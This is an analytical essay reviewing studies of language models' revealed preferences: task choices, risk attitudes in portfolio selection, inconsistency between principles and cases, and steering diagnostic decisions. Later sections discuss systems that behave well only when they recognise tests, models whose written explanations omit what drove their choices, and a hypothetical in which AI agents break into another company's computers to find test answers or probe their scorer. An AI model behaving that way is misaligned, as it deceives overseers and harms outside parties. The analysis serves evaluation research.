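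One experiment used 180 real questions from the website Quora, of nine types such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. The researchers added 20 "leisure" questions. To make these, they let models write on any topic, then had a language model write questions that would prompt similar writing. A second experiment used professional assignments from nine industries. In a third, the model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as alphabetizing 40 words or 80.

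Nearly every model picked leisure questions most often, followed by concept explanations and troubleshooting. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgements came near the bottom. The models ranked question types similarly, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models, where 1 means identical rankings. They agreed less about industries (0.53), though they generally favoured scientific and technical work over real estate. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome. With other features held constant, a model would pick such a question over an ordinary one only about 14% of the time.

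In the third experiment, models picked the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion. A general dislike of long answers doesn't explain the difference, because they compared tasks that needed equally long answers. But all the tedious tasks had right answers, unlike the creative ones. Sorting 160 words without a mistake is harder than sorting 80, so a model that aimed to get everything right would also pick the shorter list. More capable models showed the pattern more strongly, which counts against this explanation if they make fewer mistakes, though they may also be better at anticipating them.

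The name "leisure" suggests a rest from work, but the choices show only that models pick questions inviting the sort of text they produce anyway. A language model wrote all the leisure questions and people wrote the rest, so the models may have responded to some trace of that difference, even though the researchers told the question-writing model to imitate Quora's casual style.

Wang and colleagues argue that a model's choices reveal its preferences because it must then answer the question it chose. Economists use the same design with people, paying them according to what they choose, and it works because people care about money. Having to answer the chosen question gives a model a reason to choose carefully only if it already cares which question it answers, and the experiment was supposed to find out whether it does.

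The researchers randomised the order of the options and estimated its effect separately, so order doesn't explain the average rankings. The effect was large for some models. Given two equally attractive assignments, Llama 3.3 70B would pick the first with odds of 257 to 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would pick the second with odds of about 40 to 1. For GPT 5.4 the odds were only about 1.6 to 1. Llama's ranking of assignments therefore shows up mainly in the few cases where an assignment was attractive or unattractive enough to outweigh its position.

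The order of the options also complicates the finding that more capable models are more consistent. Across the 20 models, greater capability went with fewer cycles among questions (a correlation of −0.67). Leaving out the models with strong position effects weakened this correlation to −0.60. The correlation for assignments was then only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the full figures because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable if the worry is that somebody could exploit the model, since that person could also choose the order. But if a model always takes the first option, its choices show no ranking of tasks, cyclic or otherwise, and the cycles appear because the experimenter shuffled the options.

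### How far order and wording reach

Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured these effects more closely in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the returns vary. The models had to answer with a single token, "A" or "B". Seven of the models have public weights, so the researchers could read the scores for those two tokens directly instead of asking many times.

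They assumed that a model values a portfolio at

μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a positive β means that it dislikes risk. All twelve models had a positive β, from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 15, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35. The bracket comes to 261 for the first and 1,369 for the second, so a model is indifferent if β is 6/1,108, or about 0.0054. Qwen 3 (8B), at 0.0031, would tend to take the riskier portfolio, and Ministral 3 (8B), at 0.0114, the safer one.

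To remove the effect of order, Buchanan and Foster presented each pair twice with the labels swapped. They also offered pairs of identical portfolios. An indifferent chooser might be expected to split evenly, but only two models came near this, at roughly 60 to 40, and several put almost all their probability on one label. There is nothing irrational in always taking the nearer of two identical banknotes, and as Buchanan and Foster note, the choice between identical portfolios has no economic consequence. It would matter if the same habit decided choices between different portfolios, so they counted how often the seven public models stuck to the same position after a swap:

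| Pair of portfolios | Share decided by position |
|---|---|
| One has a higher return and lower risk | 0% |
| The higher return comes with higher risk | 14% |
| The model values them about equally | 42% |

So position acts mostly as a tie-breaker. The models respond to return and risk, and no rule about labels could explain why they chose the clearly better portfolio every time.

Wording has a larger effect on the size of β. The researchers repeated the test on the public models with a compact layout and with neutral synonyms, such as "select" for "choose":

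| Model | β, original wording | β, compact layout | β, neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

When the same numbers are presented in a compact layout, Gemma's aversion to risk barely changes, Llama's almost disappears, and Ministral's drops from the highest of the twelve models to about the same level as Gemma's. Buchanan and Foster conclude that language models bring a measurable risk attitude to choices that their instructions leave open. That seems right for Gemma, but Llama's measured risk attitude describes the model together with a particular prompt, so a bank that used different wording would get advice that reflected a different attitude to risk.

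Adding an irrelevant third portfolio, one worse than both of the others, also changed the odds between the original two to some degree in every model.

### General principles and particular cases

People often say one thing and do another. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) looked for the same gap in models that are now fairly old. They asked the models 23 general questions and then posed specific cases. GPT-4.1, for example, said it was morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It would swerve a driverless car away from five pedestrians if the car would then hit one other person, but not if it would hit two.

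Gu and colleagues measured how much the share of answers following a principle changed between the general question and the specific cases, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete reversal). The average was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it did not choose a side on about 84% of the general questions.

Some of these changes aren't inconsistencies. Somebody who would sacrifice one person for five hasn't agreed to sacrifice two. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and a model can answer that truthfully without having any preference about partners. Wang and colleagues also object that the specific cases were hypothetical, so the study compared two kinds of statement and observed no real choices.

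Gu and colleagues reduced the effect of wording by paraphrasing each general question ten times and by changing one feature of a case at a time. In one pair of cases, GPT-4.1 chose the better-looking partner when answering as "Peter" and the better-paid one when answering as "Kate". The options came in the same order both times, so order can't explain the difference. Order could still affect the comparison with the general question, which asked for a yes or no. A model that leans towards "yes" in one format and "A" in the other would seem to change its principles, even if its answers reflected only those leanings.

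### Steering a model by its revealed preferences

If a model's choices do reflect a trade-off, a user might want to know what it is and change it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried this with four models and four kinds of medical diagnosis. They first asked a model how probable an illness was, then separately asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They used the answers to estimate how heavily the model's decisions weighted a missed illness and a deferral, relative to a false alarm.

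If missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor who can't defer the decision should diagnose the illness whenever its probability is above one fifth, because the expected harms are equal at one fifth (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). If a model puts the probability at 30% and rules the illness out, that decision gives a missed illness less than about 2.3 times the weight of a false alarm.

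The researchers also asked the models to report their own costs. This is how often each set of costs led to the decision the model had actually made:

| Model | Costs it reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high thinking | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
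| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these decisions. In some settings the models deferred almost every time. A deferral cost near zero fits this behaviour, but so does a rule to defer whatever the patient's condition. Even so, the reported costs match the decisions so poorly that a hospital shouldn't rely on them.

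The results in the last column are harder to attribute to preferences. Telling a model its own reported probability gives it no new information about the patient, yet this made the models more decisive and changed their implied costs substantially. They may treat deferral as worse when the prompt states a probability. Or they may not use their own estimate until it appears in the prompt, in which case the original costs were calculated from beliefs the models weren't acting on. Asking for beliefs separately therefore doesn't settle whether a choice reflects a belief or a preference.

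When the researchers told a model which costs to use, its implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high thinking and 25% with minimal thinking. The implied costs still helped predict where such an instruction would improve decisions, with a correlation of 0.56 between predicted and actual improvement. The same method failed when the researchers instead supplied the true probability of illness (a correlation of −0.26), because that information also changed the implied costs.

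Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in the reported probabilities could have distorted their results. Adding random noise to the probabilities, or averaging five reports, changed the main cost estimates by at most a few per cent. These checks cover how the model states its beliefs, but they don't vary the order in which it sees the three possible decisions. That order may matter, because the effect of stating a probability shows that the decisions are sensitive to what else the prompt contains.

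### When the goal is known and the choice is not

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer may not be able to tell what a system will do in a new setting, even if she knows what it is trying to maximise and knows that it correctly predicts the results of its actions wherever she has watched it.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B, and tries to give as many patients as possible a good outcome. The outcome also depends on blood pressure. For every 100 patients who get each treatment, the record looks like this:

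| | Good blood pressure, good outcome | Good blood pressure, bad outcome | Poor blood pressure, good outcome | Poor blood pressure, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Treatment B | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Treatment B gives 60 good outcomes and A gives 40, so the system uses B. Now a hospital wants to use it for patients who are all taking another drug that gives them good blood pressure.

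Nothing changes for the 40 patients in 100 who would have had good blood pressure anyway. Among them, B gives 40 good outcomes and A gives 20. The other 60 appear in the record only with poor blood pressure, so we can't tell from the record how the system expects them to do once the drug has improved their blood pressure. If it expects all 60 to do well on A and none on B, then A would give 80 good outcomes in total and B 40, and the average utility of B minus that of A would be −0.4. If it expects the reverse, B would give 100 and A 20, and the average utility of A minus that of B would be −0.8.

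These are the lowest possible values of the two preference gaps. Because both are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues describe two complete models of the disease that fit every number in the record. Under one, the system would expect B to do better by 0.6, and under the other, it would expect A to do better by 0.4.

The 60 patients might not respond like the other 40 even after their blood pressure improved, because an unrecorded factor, such as fitness, might affect both a patient's blood pressure and the outcome. If the observer knew that the system ignored this possibility, she could predict that it would expect B to work for everyone and A for half, and would choose B. She would have learned from evidence about its beliefs that it ignored the possibility, since its choices in the record would be the same whether or not it did.

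Bellot and colleagues point out that prediction is also easier if the new condition was already common where the observer watched the system. Suppose a share *q* of patients had good blood pressure, with the same success rates of 100% for B and 50% for A. B's known lead would be 0.5*q*, and the remaining patients could reduce it by at most 1 − *q*. The observer could rule out A if 0.5*q* were larger than 1 − *q*, that is, if more than two thirds of patients had good blood pressure. In the example only 40% do. It would also help the observer to watch the system treat some patients who were already taking the second drug.

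In many cases the bounds rule options out, so this theorem doesn't mean that AI systems are generally unpredictable. But it assumes that the observer already knows the agent's utility. An observer who has to infer it also faces the uncertainty about planners and rewards.

### When the system can recognise a test

The record may have come from tests, while the new setting is not a test. Suppose one system always works carefully, and another does so only when it judges that it is being tested. If the second recognises every test, the two behave identically in all of them, so more tests of the same kind won't show which is which.

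The medical example shows how serious this problem is when the new condition is "nobody is testing". If that condition never occurs in the record, *q* is zero, and each preference gap could be as low as −1, just as it could before the observer had watched anything. A system that hides its aims would also break the assumption that the observer knows what it is maximising.

Good behaviour in tests that an AI system can recognise is poor evidence that it would behave the same way unobserved, because a system that behaves well only when it thinks it is observed would also behave well in those tests. This argument depends on the system recognising the tests, and a system that did so imperfectly would sometimes misbehave in a test it had missed. The argument also doesn't show that any system behaves differently when it thinks it is unobserved.

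Wang and colleagues accept that recent models often know when researchers are evaluating them. They think this matters less for their experiments, because the models had to do the tasks they chose and most pairs of tasks had no obvious right answer. A model seems to have little to gain by pretending to prefer technical work to real estate, but it may have a good idea of what people expect an AI to like. When Wang and colleagues let the models write freely, another model labelled 84% of the essays "contemplative". The models may have a taste for contemplation, or they may be reproducing what stories about an AI with free time usually contain.

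### Evidence besides the choice

A model's written explanation might show which of these it is, if the explanation reported what had produced the choice. When Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 why Kate should choose the better-paid partner, it cited compatibility and long-term stability. It didn't mention that Kate was a woman, the only difference between her case and Peter's, yet someone who read only the explanation would have found it sensible.

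Reasoning before choosing doesn't reliably remove the effect of the order of the options. Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain their reasoning first. In Llama 3.1 (8B), the average bias towards the first option rose from odds of about 1.2 to 1 to about 14 to 1. The bias also grew in two of the other models, and in the fourth it switched to the second option. Wang and colleagues found smaller position effects in models trained to reason at length than in models that answered immediately. Both results may be right, because training a model to reason is different from asking it to explain itself, but the models in each group also differed in other ways.

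Measurements inside a model don't rely on the model's own reports. The scores that Buchanan and Foster read are a simple example, and they show how close a choice was without repeating it. But they are scores for writing "A" or "B", so they measure the same tendency as the choices, only more precisely. To find something more like a motive, a researcher would have to find an internal state that stays tied to the task when the task's label and wording change, and show that altering this state alters the choice.

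To test their method on a known preference, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to choose as if β were 0.0045. On new portfolios, the method recovered a value of 0.00456. After this training, the model also split its choices almost evenly between identical portfolios. The method can therefore find a stable ranking when there is one, so it probably didn't cause the unstable results for the untrained model. The recovered value doesn't show that the model now worries about losing money.

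Another test, the one Guala used for hermit crabs, is to change the incentives. If a model prefers one task to another, the promise of the preferred task might make it work harder. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), cited by Wang and colleagues, tried to improve models' performance this way and found no reliable effect. The models may not have believed the promise, or may already have been doing their best. But if a model's supposed preferences never affect how it acts outside the menus it chooses from, saying that it prefers a task means little more than that it picks the task from menus.

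The motive can matter even when an observer knows what a system did. Suppose several AI agents taking a test of hacking skills break into another company's computers. They could be looking for the answers to the test or trying to find out how the program that scores them works, and the break-in is consistent with both. An investigator who read the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another might judge that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer.

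That judgement would rest on what the agents wrote, which may leave out what moved them, as GPT-4.1's explanation did. Both motives may also be steps towards getting a high score, but they lead to different predictions. If the agents knew that the answers weren't stored anywhere they could reach, those looking for answers would have no reason to break in, while those studying the scorer still would.
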